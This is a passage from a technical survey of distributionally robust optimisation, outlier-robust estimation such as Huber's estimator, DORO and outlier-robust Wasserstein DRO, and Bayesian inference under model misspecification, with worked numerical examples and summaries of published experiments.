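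When the set is chosen by judgement, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss in deployment if the deployment distribution is in the set. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, point out that such a bound does not show whether another rule would have done better. For example, A is chosen at a radius of 0.1. If the bad case has probability 0.22 in deployment, A's bound of 2 holds, but B has the lower loss. A rule's regret is its expected loss minus that of the best rule. The section on reward models covers methods that minimise worst-case regret directly.

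### When the centre is a fitted model

So far the ball has been centred on the empirical distribution, which approaches the data-generating distribution as the sample grows. If the ball is instead centred on a fitted parametric model and the family is wrong, the centre approaches only the best member of that family, so the radius must cover a modelling error that more data do not reduce.

This error can be large even when the model has the right mean. The normal distribution fitted to the losses of B has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 3.2, but its W₁ distance from the true distribution, which puts probability 0.8 on 0 and 0.2 on 8, is 2.09. Any W₁ ball around the fitted model that contains the true distribution therefore has a radius of at least 2.09, whatever the sample size. The worst expected loss of B over such a ball is at least 1.6 + 2.09 = 3.69, so the learner always picks A, although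 B is better. A ball around the empirical distribution would shrink as the sample grew, and the learner would eventually switch to B.

Iyengar and colleagues argue that a fitted model can nevertheless be worth its error when the data have many coordinates and the loss is complicated. They assume that the fitted model's distance from the truth is, with high probability, at most

E + (C/n)^a × log(1/η)

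where E is the modelling error, C measures the complexity of the parametric family, a is a rate, often 1/2, and η is the allowed probability of failure. For a normal model with a known covariance matrix, C is proportional to the number of coordinates m and a is 1/2.

To see how the radius affects the decision, let L(θ) be the true expected loss of a rule and L̂(θ) the objective that the learner minimises. If θ̂ is the learner's choice and θ* the best rule, then

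L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≤ [L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂)] + [L̂(θ*) − L(θ*)]

The inequality holds because L̂(θ̂) is at most L̂(θ*). In ERM, the first bracket can be large because the learner may pick a rule whose empirical loss is low only by chance, so a bound has to allow for every rule the learner could have picked. If the objective is a worst case over a ball that contains the truth, the first bracket is never positive. The second bracket, the penalty for caution, depends only on how much taking the worst case over the ball raises the loss of the best rule.

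The table gives the bounds without constants and logarithms. K is the complexity of the set of losses that the rules can produce, M is the largest possible loss, and V measures how much the best rule's loss varies. For W₁ balls, V is the Lipschitz modulus.

| Centre | Method | Bound on the excess expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution | ERM | √(M × L(θ*) × K/n) |
| Empirical distribution | DRO with a small radius | V × √(K/n) |
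| Empirical distribution | DRO that covers the truth | V × n^(−1/m) |
| Fitted model | No ball | V × (√(C/n) + E) + M × E^(3/4) |
| Fitted model | DRO that covers the truth | V × (√(C/n) + E) |

Using the fitted model removes both K and the exponent 1/m from the bound but adds E. Suppose m = 10, C = 10, E = 0.2 and all other constants are 1. With a thousand observations, the bound is 0.30V for the fitted model and 0.50V for the covering ball around the empirical distribution. The fitted model's bound stays smaller until n is close to ten million. If E is 0.4 instead, the two bounds are already equal at about a thousand observations.

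These are upper bounds, so a method with a smaller bound may not perform better. The learner also has to know E to set the radius. Comparing the fitted model with the sample gives only a rough estimate of E, because the sample may be a distance of order n^(−1/m) from the true distribution.

Kuhn and colleagues describe a set for learners who trust only the mean and covariance of their model. It contains every distribution whose mean and covariance are close to the sample's. If the data-generating distribution has light tails, a radius of order 1/√n is enough for the set to include it, whatever its shape. However, the set does not shrink to a single distribution as the sample grows. Their proof that the worst-case loss converges to the true optimum assumes a quadratic loss and an elliptical data-generating distribution, such as a normal. Ambiguity sets can also be built from a Bayesian posterior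 (see the section on Bayesian inference).

### Correcting the model before choosing the radius

If held-out cases show how a model errs, the learner can correct the model and use a smaller ball. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this for models that predict the distribution of a single number, such as the length of a power cut, from context such as the weather.

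For each held-out case, they calculate the probability that the model gave to an outcome no larger than the observed one. If the model is right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the model predicts that half of all power cuts last at most 10 hours, but only 30 per cent of the held-out ones do. If the model places 30 per cent of its probability below 6 hours, the correction moves that point up to 10 hours. They repeat this at every probability level and estimate how the pattern varies with context, which gives a map from the model's outcomes to corrected ones.

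Zhou and colleagues apply the map to every distribution in the ball, which changes both the ball's centre and its shape. The adversary's changes are still measured on the model's original scale. If the map stretches a tail that was too short in the model, the adversary can therefore move outcomes further in that tail for the same measured distance.

For outcomes in a bounded interval, a radius that covers the truth with probability 1 − η is the length of the interval times

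error of the estimated map + √(log(4/η)/(2k))

where the error is measured on the probability scale and k is the number of scenarios simulated from the model. With outcomes between 0 and 48 hours, η = 0.1 and a thousand scenarios, the second term adds 2.1 hours, and further simulation can reduce it. The first term shrinks as the held-out sample grows. By contrast, refitting a model from the wrong family leaves a minimum radius equal to the distance between the truth and the distribution to which the refitted model converges.

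The method improves on refitting because it estimates the map flexibly, which avoids the fixed modelling error. But flexible estimates need a lot of data when there are many context variables, so convergence can again be slow. For one estimator that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the error shrinks at best like n^(−1/(2+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of context variables. With ten context variables, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data.

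They tested the method on simulated data with a normal model that was wrong in four ways:

- The mean shifted between training and deployment.
- The variance rose near the context of interest.
- The outcomes followed a skewed Gumbel distribution with a heavier upper tail.
- The outcomes included a rare group of very large values.

They plotted regret, averaged over 100 repetitions, against the number of calibration cases. In the last three settings, the methods that used the correction had consistently lower regret than a Wasserstein ball around either the original or the retrained model. Reshaping the ball, rather than correcting only its centre, helped most in the setting with rare large values. When only the mean shifted, a normal model with a new mean was correct, so retraining became competitive in large samples.

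Their other test used power cuts recorded by an electric utility in Indianapolis between 2014 and 2024. The original model used data up to 2016, and each method set monthly procurement levels from January 2017. The ball around the original model made decisions increasingly cautious, and periodic retraining reduced but did not eliminate this problem. The corrected methods had lower and steadier regret for most of the period, including for the longest power cuts. Reshaping the ball generally did at least as well as using the corrected model without a ball, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the correction.

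In these experiments, Zhou and colleagues used validation data to choose the radius, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. They caution that covering realised or average losses in validation data does not guarantee that the ball contains the whole distribution, so their theorem does not apply to the radii they tested.

### Training the predictor for the robust decision

The methods above fit a model before choosing a decision, but a model can also be trained to produce good decisions. In *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026) do this for decisions with linear costs, such as how much freight to send along each route. Only the mean cost of each route matters here, so they use a ball of cost vectors around the prediction instead of an ambiguity set.

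Suppose a model predicts costs of 10 and 11 for two routes. The cheapest plan sends everything along the first route, but a small change in the prediction can send everything along the second. Tan and colleagues add a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of the squared shares sent along each route. With γ = 2, the plan sends 75 per cent along the first route, and the plan changes gradually as the prediction changes. This plan also minimises the worst-case cost over all cost vectors within a distance of 1.58 of the prediction. For a fixed γ, this distance varies with the plan, just as a fixed KL penalty corresponds to different radii for different problems.

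Tan and colleagues then choose the model's parameters to minimise the actual cost of the penalised plans on past data. A simpler approach adds the penalty only in deployment, but the model is then trained for a different decision rule from the one used. In experiments on transport and portfolio problems, they compared their method with this approach, with least-squares prediction and with training for unpenalised decisions. In every reported setting, their method's decision loss was the lowest or comparable to the lowest. The advantage was clearest with few samples, many decision variables or a badly misspecified model.

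The gains often came with worse predictions. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a training loss that favours accuracy where it affects decisions. The scale of the predictions may also contribute, because doubling every predicted cost has the same effect on the plan as halving γ. In the example, doubling the predictions to 20 and 22 sends everything along the first route again. Joint training can therefore cancel some of the intended caution by exaggerating the predicted differences, unless the model class limits their size.

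Tan and colleagues treat γ as given, and their theory does not determine it. They give bounds on excess loss that are proportional to 1/γ, and they suggest more robust decisions when data are scarce. But a large γ makes every plan a nearly equal split, which leaves less to learn and may itself have a high cost. They also minimise a convex substitute for the actual cost, and when γ is above a threshold, training on this substitute can converge to a predictor that remains suboptimal however much data it uses.

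When the model is misspecified, joint training, which trains the model through the decision, can lead to lower regret than fitting the model first. With a correct model family and enough data, fitting the model first leads to lower regret. Tan and colleagues cite this 2023 result by Elmachtoub and co-authors, which is for methods without the robust step.

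## Robust statistics and inference from contaminated data

Defining a ball of distributions around the data protects against later data that differ from those recorded, but this method assumes that the recorded data are sound. Robust statistics studies estimators that stay close to the correct value when a small fraction of the data is corrupt.

### Models of contamination

Huber's 1964 model mixes the data-generating distribution P with an unknown distribution H:

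observed distribution = (1 − ε)P + εH

In Huber's model, a share ε of the cases comes from an arbitrary distribution H. The adversary can add bad cases but cannot choose which good ones disappear. A total variation ball also allows selective removal. Suppose a loss of 8 has probability 0.4 and a faulty sensor records half of these losses as 0. The observed distribution is then at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the true one, but Huber's model can produce it only if ε is at least 0.5.

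In a stronger model, an adversary inspects the sample and then replaces up to εn of its observations. In other models, every observation can shift slightly, as happens with rounding.

### Limiting the pull of a few cases

From the late 1960s, the statistician Frank Hampel developed two measures of the damage that bad cases can do. The influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a point x on an estimate T:

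influence of x = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)P + ε × point mass at x) − T(P)]/ε

The influence of a point x on the mean is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x moves away. The median of a smooth distribution is influenced equally by every x on the same side, however far away it is. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the sample that an adversary must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one observation is enough for the mean, while the median requires replacing about half the sample.

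Huber proposed an estimator between the two. It minimises the average Huber loss, which for an error t is

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| < k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise

A case further than k from the estimate influences it no more than a case exactly k away. Trimming is cruder, since it discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The table shows the results of these estimators for the losses of rule B, which are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8.

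| Estimator | Estimate | Estimate if the 8 becomes 8,000 | Replacements needed for breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6 | 1,600 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Huber's estimator, k = 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 3 |

As k increases, Huber's estimate rises until it reaches the mean at k = 6.4. Huber proved that, with the right k for each ε, his estimator has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples among estimators that shift along with the data. The proof assumes that P is normal and H is symmetric, so contamination adds variance to the estimate but not bias.

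Losses are rarely symmetric, so their median can differ from their mean. If B has genuine losses of 8 in a fifth of the population and 0 in the rest, its expected loss is 1.6, but its median loss is 0 however large the sample. Estimating a mean from contaminated data therefore requires an assumption about the tails. Deleting a share ε of a distribution with standard deviation s changes its mean by at most s√(ε/(1 − ε)). B has a standard deviation of 3.2, and deleting its losses of 8 reaches this limit, because 3.2 × √(0.2/0.8) = 1.6. A learner who assumes only that the standard deviation is at most s must accept an error of order s√ε, even with unlimited data.

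With d coordinates, taking the median of each one separately gives a squared error of order d(1/n + ε²). Tukey's median, the point that lies deepest in the data from every direction, reduces this to d/n + ε². With a hundred coordinates and a very large sample, that cuts the distance from the true centre by a factor of ten. Tukey's median is intractable to compute in high dimensions, but from 2016 onwards researchers found fast algorithms whose error from contamination does not grow with the dimension. One of them repeatedly finds a direction in which the data vary too much and removes cases along it. This works if the clean data are known to be well behaved, because a small group of outliers can shift the mean far only by raising the variance in some direction.

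### Repairing the data or preparing for a shift

Blanchet and colleagues reserve the min-max criterion for shifts after the decision. When the corruption came first, they let the learner choose a rule together with a favourable repair of the data:

min_θ min_{Q ∈ R} E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)]

where R contains the distributions that the data might have come from before the corruption.

The order of events motivates the min-min formula but does not prove that it works. The learner sees the data but does not know which cases the adversary changed. Blanchet and colleagues also judge a robust estimator by its worst performance over all allowed contaminations, a min-max criterion. An estimator built from the min-min formula needs a separate proof of its performance under that criterion.

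Suppose the learner allows for errors in 20 per cent of the probability mass. An optimistic learner discards the worst fifth of B's losses, which leaves a mean of 0, so it prefers B to A, whose loss is always 2. A pessimistic learner discards the best fifth, leaving losses of 0, 0, 0 and 8, with a mean of 2. It is therefore indifferent between A and B, and would prefer A if it allowed for errors in more than 20 per cent of the mass.

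The same data and budget thus support opposite estimates, and the learner can choose between them only by knowing how the 8 arose. If the 8 is a typing error for 0.8, the optimistic estimate is close. But if a sensor recorded another 8 as 0, the correct mean is 3.2 and even the pessimistic estimate is too low. To find out, the learner has to consult the original record or measure the case again.

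### Which robust estimators have the min-min form

With squared loss, any estimator fits the formula trivially if R contains only a point mass at the estimate, so it is more useful to ask which estimators arise from a natural choice of R.

If R contains every distribution left after deleting a share ε of the sample, the formula keeps the cases closest to θ, which gives least trimmed squares, an established robust method. The trimmed mean instead removes equal numbers of cases from both ends, even when all the suspect values lie on one side.

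Huber's estimator fits if a helper can move data points at a price of k per unit of distance. For an error t, the lowest value of

(t − s)²/2 + k|s|

over all moves s is exactly Huber's loss. This helper is the reverse of the Wasserstein adversary who pays for distance. For B with k = 1, the helper moves the 8 to 1.25, and the mean of the repaired data is 0.25, as in the table.

The median fits less neatly. In a 2023 result reported by Blanchet and colleagues, Nan Jiang and Weijun Xie minimise ω₁(θ − ξ₁)² + … + ωₙ(θ − ξₙ)² over θ and over positive weights whose reciprocals sum to n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best weights turn this sum into the square of the mean absolute error, which is lowest at the median. However, weights that satisfy the constraint sum to more than 1 unless they are all equal, so the repaired data generally do not form a probability distribution.

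Some min-min estimators provably achieve the best possible error rate. Blanchet and colleagues derive one such result from work by Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt on estimating a mean when the clean data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Here R contains the distributions close to the sample in total variation whose mean barely changes when a small share of the mass is deleted. The error is of order σ(ε√log(1/ε) + √(d/n)), where σ measures the spread.

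Optimism also makes computation harder, because the joint minimisation is usually not convex. For example, if the data are 0, 0, 10 and 10 and the learner may discard half of them, estimates of 0 and 10 can each fit the two remaining points perfectly.

### Why DRO amplifies outliers

A reweighting adversary gives extra weight to errors with large losses, which is why chi-square DRO did so badly on the shuffled labels earlier. Even rare errors can gain a lot of weight. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are errors with the same large loss and the rest have a loss of 0. ERM gives the errors 1 per cent of the weight, a ball with φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 and radius 0.1 gives them 5.4 per cent, and CVaR over the worst 5 per cent gives them 20 per cent. In a ball of radius δ, the extra weight is roughly √(2δε), where ε is the share of errors, so it falls more slowly than ε.

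Whether a Wasserstein ball has the same weakness is disputed. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) argues that the estimator is robust because a well-chosen radius includes the clean distribution and excludes the outlying one. Such a radius can exist. If a share q of the data comes from an outlying distribution at W₁ distance D from the clean one, the observed mixture is qD from the clean distribution and (1 − q)D from the outlying one. But a ball of radius qD around the mixture also contains a mixture with twice the share of outliers, which the adversary can choose. The required radius also grows with D, so more distant outliers make the learner more conservative.

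### DORO: trimming before hedging

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) traced poor results from DRO to outliers. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. CVaR and chi-square DRO had lower test accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training although their losses fell steadily. They then removed the 200 cases with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 cases were gone. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data.

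That test does not show that the removed cases were errors, since some may have been genuine but difficult. In a second, clearer test, flipping 20 per cent of the labels in the reduced data set made ERM only slightly worse but made both DRO methods much less accurate and stable.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), puts a helper in front of the adversary. The helper removes a share ε of the data to make the worst-case loss as low as possible, and the adversary then reweights what is left. In training, each step works on a small batch of cases:

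1. Compute the losses and sort them.
2. Discard the share ε with the highest losses.
3. Compute the CVaR or chi-square objective on the remaining cases.
4. Update the rule to lower that objective.

DORO recomputes the losses at every step, so a case discarded at one step can be used again later. Suppose a sample has 90 losses of 0, nine of 8 and one of 100, where the 100 is a typing error for 0. CVaR over the worst tenth is 17.2 on the observed data and 7.2 on the correct data. DORO with ε = 0.01 discards the 100 and gives 7.3. However, on the five losses of rule B with ε = 0.2, DORO discards the only bad case and gives 0 for any radius.

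Zhai and colleagues bound how far the DRO objective on clean data can be above its minimum when a rule is chosen by minimising the DORO objective. If the fourth moment of the loss is bounded, the bound is of order ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for chi-square DRO. With 1 per cent contamination (ε = 0.01), these factors are 0.03 and 0.32. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates in general.

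A second guarantee covers hidden groups that make up at least a fraction α of the clean population. If the mean squared loss is at most σ², the expected loss of the worst such group is at most the larger of three times the CVaR version of the DORO objective and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α. The assumption on the mean squared loss already limits that group's expected loss to σ/√α, so the guarantee adds information only when ε is below about a ninth of α.

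The experiments used COMPAS and two larger data sets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, and the task is to detect toxic ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, out of 4 groups in COMPAS and 16 in each of the other data sets.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
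|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO has higher worst-group accuracy than plain DRO in every comparison, but several gains are within the margin of error. On CelebA, the 95 per cent interval is 67.8 ± 3.2 for chi-square DRO and 68.3 ± 1.8 with DORO. Zhai and colleagues describe the improvement in average accuracy as consistent, but here it fell slightly, from 83.9 to 82.2 per cent, against 95.0 for ERM. Training became steadier with DORO, as the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for chi-square DRO.

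The DORO paper used validation data with group labels to choose the final model. It tested several ways of choosing without labels and found none satisfactory. A learner who does not know the groups can therefore run DORO but may be unable to pick a good model from the results.

### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, allow for two kinds of damage to the data. Every case may have moved a little, and an adversary may have replaced a share ε of the cases. Their computable method works as follows:

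1. Trim each coordinate separately to get a rough centre z₀ for the clean data.
2. Consider every distribution that results from deleting a share ε of the data, rescaling the rest, and moving it by a Wasserstein distance of at most ρ.
3. Keep only the distributions whose mean squared distance from z₀ is at most σ².
4. Choose the rule with the lowest worst expected loss over the distributions that remain.

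Unlike in DORO, the adversary decides what to delete in step 2, and it deletes cases with low losses. Protection against outliers comes from the limit on spread in step 3. Suppose the five losses of B are themselves the data, with ε = 0.2, z₀ = 0 and no movement. If σ = 4, the adversary deletes a zero and the worst expected loss is 2. If σ = 2, the weight on the 8 can be at most 4/64, and the worst expected loss falls to 0.5. With σ still at 2, replacing the 8 with 8,000 would reduce the worst expected loss to 0.0005, because the larger loss could carry so little weight. The learner's choice of σ therefore reflects a judgement about whether a loss of 8 is believable.

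For the guarantee with W₁, assume that the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction and that the best rule's loss has Lipschitz modulus L. Apart from sampling error, the learner's expected loss exceeds the best possible one by at most a constant times

L × (ρ + √(dε))

Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. If the best rule's loss depends on only k linear features of the data, a refined bound replaces d with k. With 1 per cent contamination and a hundred coordinates, √(dε) is 1, but √(kε) is 0.1 for a single feature. Matching these bounds requires knowing the size of the small movements and either ε or σ, at least up to constant factors.

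They tested the method on linear regression with ten-dimensional data and 10 to 100 cases. In a tenth of the cases, they multiplied the inputs by 8 and the outcomes by −64, and they added 0.1 to every outcome. The method had a low excess loss when its assumed ε was 10 or 20 per cent. The comparison favours their method because they designed the corruption to make the excess loss of ordinary Wasserstein DRO grow without limit as the corruption becomes more extreme. They also measured the loss on the clean version of the same sample, which tests recovery from corruption but not protection against a later shift.

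### Treating corruption and shift separately

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object to putting both errors into one ambiguity set. They show that as ρ goes to zero, the set used by Nietert and colleagues leads to a variant of CVaR that keeps the cases with the highest losses, the opposite of what robust estimation does. The main argument of Li and colleagues uses a set without the limit on spread. In the example above, the objection holds in full at σ = 4, where the limit has no effect, but not at σ = 2.

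They propose to clean the data and hedge against the shift in separate parts of the calculation. For a linear predictor with a convex Lipschitz loss, the worst case over a W₁ ball around the clean distribution equals the mean loss plus a norm penalty, as derived earlier. Only the mean loss depends on the data. Their algorithm minimises this sum iteratively, using a robust mean estimator to compute the weighted average of the inputs needed at each step. The learner's worst-case loss is then within a constant times σζ‖θ\*‖√ε of the optimum, where σ² bounds the variance of the inputs in every direction, ζ is the Lipschitz modulus of the loss and θ\* is the best rule.

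This error does not grow with the number of coordinates, although the required sample size does. With ρ = 0 the method reduces to robust learning, and with ε = 0 to ordinary DRO. Li and colleagues point out that DORO's training procedure has no comparable guarantee, because it may not come close to minimising its objective. Their own theorem covers linear predictors and shifts in the inputs, not deep networks.

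Researchers have also added trimming to other forms of DRO. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) places a DORO-style filter in front of a Bayesian criterion and proves that the procedure converges if filtering eventually removes the effect of the outliers.

### Rare groups that look like errors

No method can tell a rare genuine group from a cluster of errors if both would produce the same data. Suppose rule A has a loss of 2 on every observed case, while rule B has a loss of 0 on 99 per cent of them and 8 on the rest. If the 1 per cent are a real group and the aim is to minimise the loss of the worst-served group, A is better, with a loss of 2 against 8. If they are recording errors, B is better, with a loss of 0 against 2. The sample has the same distribution in both situations, so any method makes the same choice in both, even with unlimited data. Choosing B adds 6 to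 the loss if the group is real, and choosing A adds 2 if the 1 per cent are errors.

The CelebA experiment comes close to this situation. The smallest group makes up about 0.8 per cent of the data, and in one series of tests DORO had its highest worst-group accuracy when it discarded 0.5 per cent of each batch. Zhai and colleagues suspect that the same share of the data is erroneous. But if the discarded cases all came from the smallest group, DORO would remove more than half of that group. Comparing a random sample of the discarded photographs with their labels would show whether DORO is discarding errors or valid examples from the smallest group.

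## Bayesian inference and decisions when the model family is wrong

A Bayesian learner starts with a family of distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, and a prior π, which assigns probabilities to those values before any data arrive. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each θ by its likelihood, the probability or density that P_θ gives to the observed data, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the family contains the data-generating distribution P, the posterior normally concentrates on it as data accumulate. Otherwise, the learner can become increasingly certain of a model that leads to the wrong decision.

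### Where the posterior concentrates

With many cases, the average log-likelihood of θ approaches E_P[log p_θ(ξ)], where p_θ is the density of P_θ. If p is the density of P, then

KL(P, P_θ) = E_P[log p(ξ)] − E_P[log p_θ(ξ)]

Only the last term depends on θ, so the member with the highest expected log-likelihood is also the closest to P in KL divergence. The ratio of its likelihood to that of any other member grows exponentially with the sample size, and under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates around it.

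The nearest member can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the losses of rule B are close to 0 with probability 0.7 and close to 8 with probability 0.3, and the learner assumes a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|ξ − θ|). The expected log-likelihood is highest when θ is the median loss, which is close to 0. The learner therefore expects almost no loss from B and prefers it to rule A, which always has a loss of 2, although the true expected loss of B is 2.4. More data make the learner more certain of the wrong estimate. With a normal family, the learner would have chosen A, because the nearest member has the right mean.

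The width of the posterior can be wrong as well. Suppose the bad case has probability 0.2 and the learner assumes normal losses with a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 3.2. After a hundred cases and with a flat prior, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.32 across samples. The learner's 95 per cent interval therefore contains the true mean in only about 47 per cent of samples. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, point out that the posterior narrows at this rate whether or not it is concentrating on a model that resembles the data. The problem goes unnoticed in small samples because there is too little data to detect small errors in the model.

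### Bayes' rule as a penalised fit

Bayes' rule also solves an optimisation problem. Let s(θ, ξ) measure how badly θ fits a case, let S(θ) be the sum over the observed cases, and let w be the weight on the data. Suppose the learner may hold any distribution q over θ and chooses the one that minimises

w × E_q[S(θ)] + KL(q, π)

To solve it, define q_w as the distribution proportional to π(θ) × exp(−w × S(θ)). The definition of KL gives

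w × E_q[S(θ)] + KL(q, π) = KL(q, q_w) − log E_π[exp(−w × S(θ))]

Only KL(q, q_w) depends on q, so the minimum is at q = q_w. This is the Gibbs variational formula. If s is the negative log density, −log p_θ(ξ), and w is 1, then q_w is the ordinary posterior.

The algebra is the same as for entropic risk, with the sign of the loss reversed. In DRO, the KL term limits how far the adversary can change the distribution of cases, whereas here it limits how far the learner's beliefs can move from the prior. Within that limit, the learner lowers the probability of parameters that fit badly. A larger w makes the learner's beliefs follow the data more closely.

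If a learner must report a single θ, the penalty −log π(θ) replaces the KL term. Wang and Wang note that a normal prior then gives a penalty on the squared length of θ, and a Laplace prior gives the lasso's penalty on absolute values.

### Giving the data less weight

Setting w below 1 gives a tempered posterior, in which each case counts as only a fraction of a case. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show why this can help even when the family contains a good model. They simulated regression data with 50 inputs, only the first four of which affected the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The learner compared linear models of increasing size, each assuming the same noise variance for every case. In the data, a coin toss decided whether each case was ordinary, with noise variance 1/20, or "easy", with every input and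 the outcome exactly zero.

The easy cases lie exactly on the line the learner is trying to find, and the member of the model family closest to the truth in KL divergence has the right four coefficients. Yet the ordinary posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, predicted badly, and underestimated its own prediction error. It recovered only in very large samples, and needed even more data when the learner could choose among 100 inputs. With a correct model, the extra inputs made almost no difference.

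The problem comes from averaging over models. When all inputs are zero, errors in a model's coefficients do not affect its prediction. A mixture of large models with little noise can therefore be almost certain about these easy cases and uncertain about the others, which no single model can do. Bayes' rule favours the mixture because it describes the distribution of outcomes better than the best single model, but its regression line is worse. Trimming the cases with the largest errors would not help either, because those are the informative ones.

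Grünwald and van Ommen call w the learning rate and choose it with an algorithm named SafeBayes:

1. For each candidate w, from 1 down to 1/256, compute the tempered posterior from all cases before case i.
2. Calculate the log loss, −log p_θ, on case i for each θ, and average it over that posterior.
3. Add up these averages over all cases and choose the w with the lowest total.

The usual Bayesian score averages the densities before taking the logarithm, so a mixture can score well even when its members predict badly on their own. In the experiments, choosing w by this score gave a value close to 1 and did not improve predictions. SafeBayes averages the logarithms instead, which penalises a posterior whose members disagree. It selected values of w below 1, found the right number of inputs quickly, and predicted far better than ordinary Bayes. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse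 than ordinary Bayes.

For a fixed noise variance, tempering acts as ridge regularisation. If the prior gives each coefficient the same variance as the noise, the tempered posterior mean minimises MSE + ‖θ‖²/(wn). By the earlier result on ridge regression, this objective equals the worst-case MSE over balanced moves of the inputs with a W₂ radius of 1/√(wn). With 100 cases, lowering w from 1 to 0.4 raises the radius from 0.10 to 0.16.

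The experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and do not prove that the posterior stays wrong forever when the number of inputs is unlimited. The existing guarantee for SafeBayes assumes bounded density ratios, which excludes normal noise, and applies to an average of the posteriors from all sample sizes so far. Tempering also does not change which member of the model family is nearest to the true distribution, so in the Laplace example, given enough data, a learner with a flat prior still expects almost no loss from B at any fixed positive w.

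### Allowing for slightly corrupted data

Miller and Dunson derive a tempered posterior differently. They assume that the learner observes a slightly corrupted version of clean data that follow the model exactly. Ordinary Bayes conditions on the clean data being equal to the observed data, which is false under this assumption. Their coarsened posterior instead conditions on the empirical distributions of the clean and observed data being within a distance R of each other.

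The learner rarely knows R, so Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. With KL as the distance, the coarsened posterior is then approximately a tempered posterior with

w = α/(α + n)

The n cases count as nα/(α + n) cases, a number that never exceeds α. Samples much smaller than α therefore count almost in full, but the posterior stops narrowing once n is well above α. Some uncertainty should remain, because more data of the same kind do not reveal how the corruption changed the data.

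"Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening" gives the example of testing whether a coin is fair, with a prior probability of one half that it is. The learner expects corruption to shift the share of heads by about 0.02, which corresponds to a coarsening parameter of α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair but corruption raises the recorded share of heads to 0.51. After 100,000 tosses, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior probability is 0.96. If the recorded share is instead 0.56, a shift well beyond the expected 0.02, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.004.

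The method also helps with models whose size is not fixed in advance. Miller and Dunson simulated data from two skewed groups and fitted a mixture of normal distributions with an unknown number of components. The ordinary posterior kept adding components as the sample grew, because it takes several normal distributions to approximate one skewed group. The coarsened posterior settled on two components.

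Coarsening accounts for a small distortion of the whole sample and so reduces the overconfidence that comes from ignoring it. Its main drawback is that the learner has to guess the size of the distortion. If the model is more accurate than that guess implies, the posterior stays wider than necessary.

### Choosing what the posterior aims for

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, drop the requirement that s be a negative log density. They argue that a learner without a model of the data can still update beliefs about any quantity that minimises an expected loss, using the distribution proportional to π(θ) × exp(−w × S(θ)). The nearest member in KL then no longer matters. In the Laplace example, with squared error as s, the posterior concentrates on the mean, 2.4, and the learner chooses A.

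The argument rests on coherence, which requires that beliefs be the same whether the learner processes two cases together or one after the other, using the beliefs from the first as the prior for the second. The exponential form ensures this because exp(−w(s₁ + s₂)) equals exp(−ws₁)exp(−ws₂). Bissiri and Walker (2009), in *On Bayesian learning from Bernoulli observations*, report that KL is the only divergence in a broad class that preserves coherence when it measures the distance from the prior.

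*A Robust Bayesian Exponentially Tilted Empirical Likelihood Method* (2018) uses the framework to justify a posterior without a parametric likelihood, and notes that the prior's influence disappears in large samples. In smaller samples, the choice of w matters. Converting losses from pounds to pence multiplies squared errors by 10,000, so a fixed w would make the posterior a hundred times narrower relative to the data. A log density avoids this problem because a change of units only adds a constant. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the learner must calibrate w against the prior for the posterior to keep its meaning as a probability.

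Using a general loss addresses a mismatch between fitting the data and making the decision. It does not by itself protect against outliers, which influence a squared-error posterior as much as they influence a sample mean.

### Putting the prior on the data distribution

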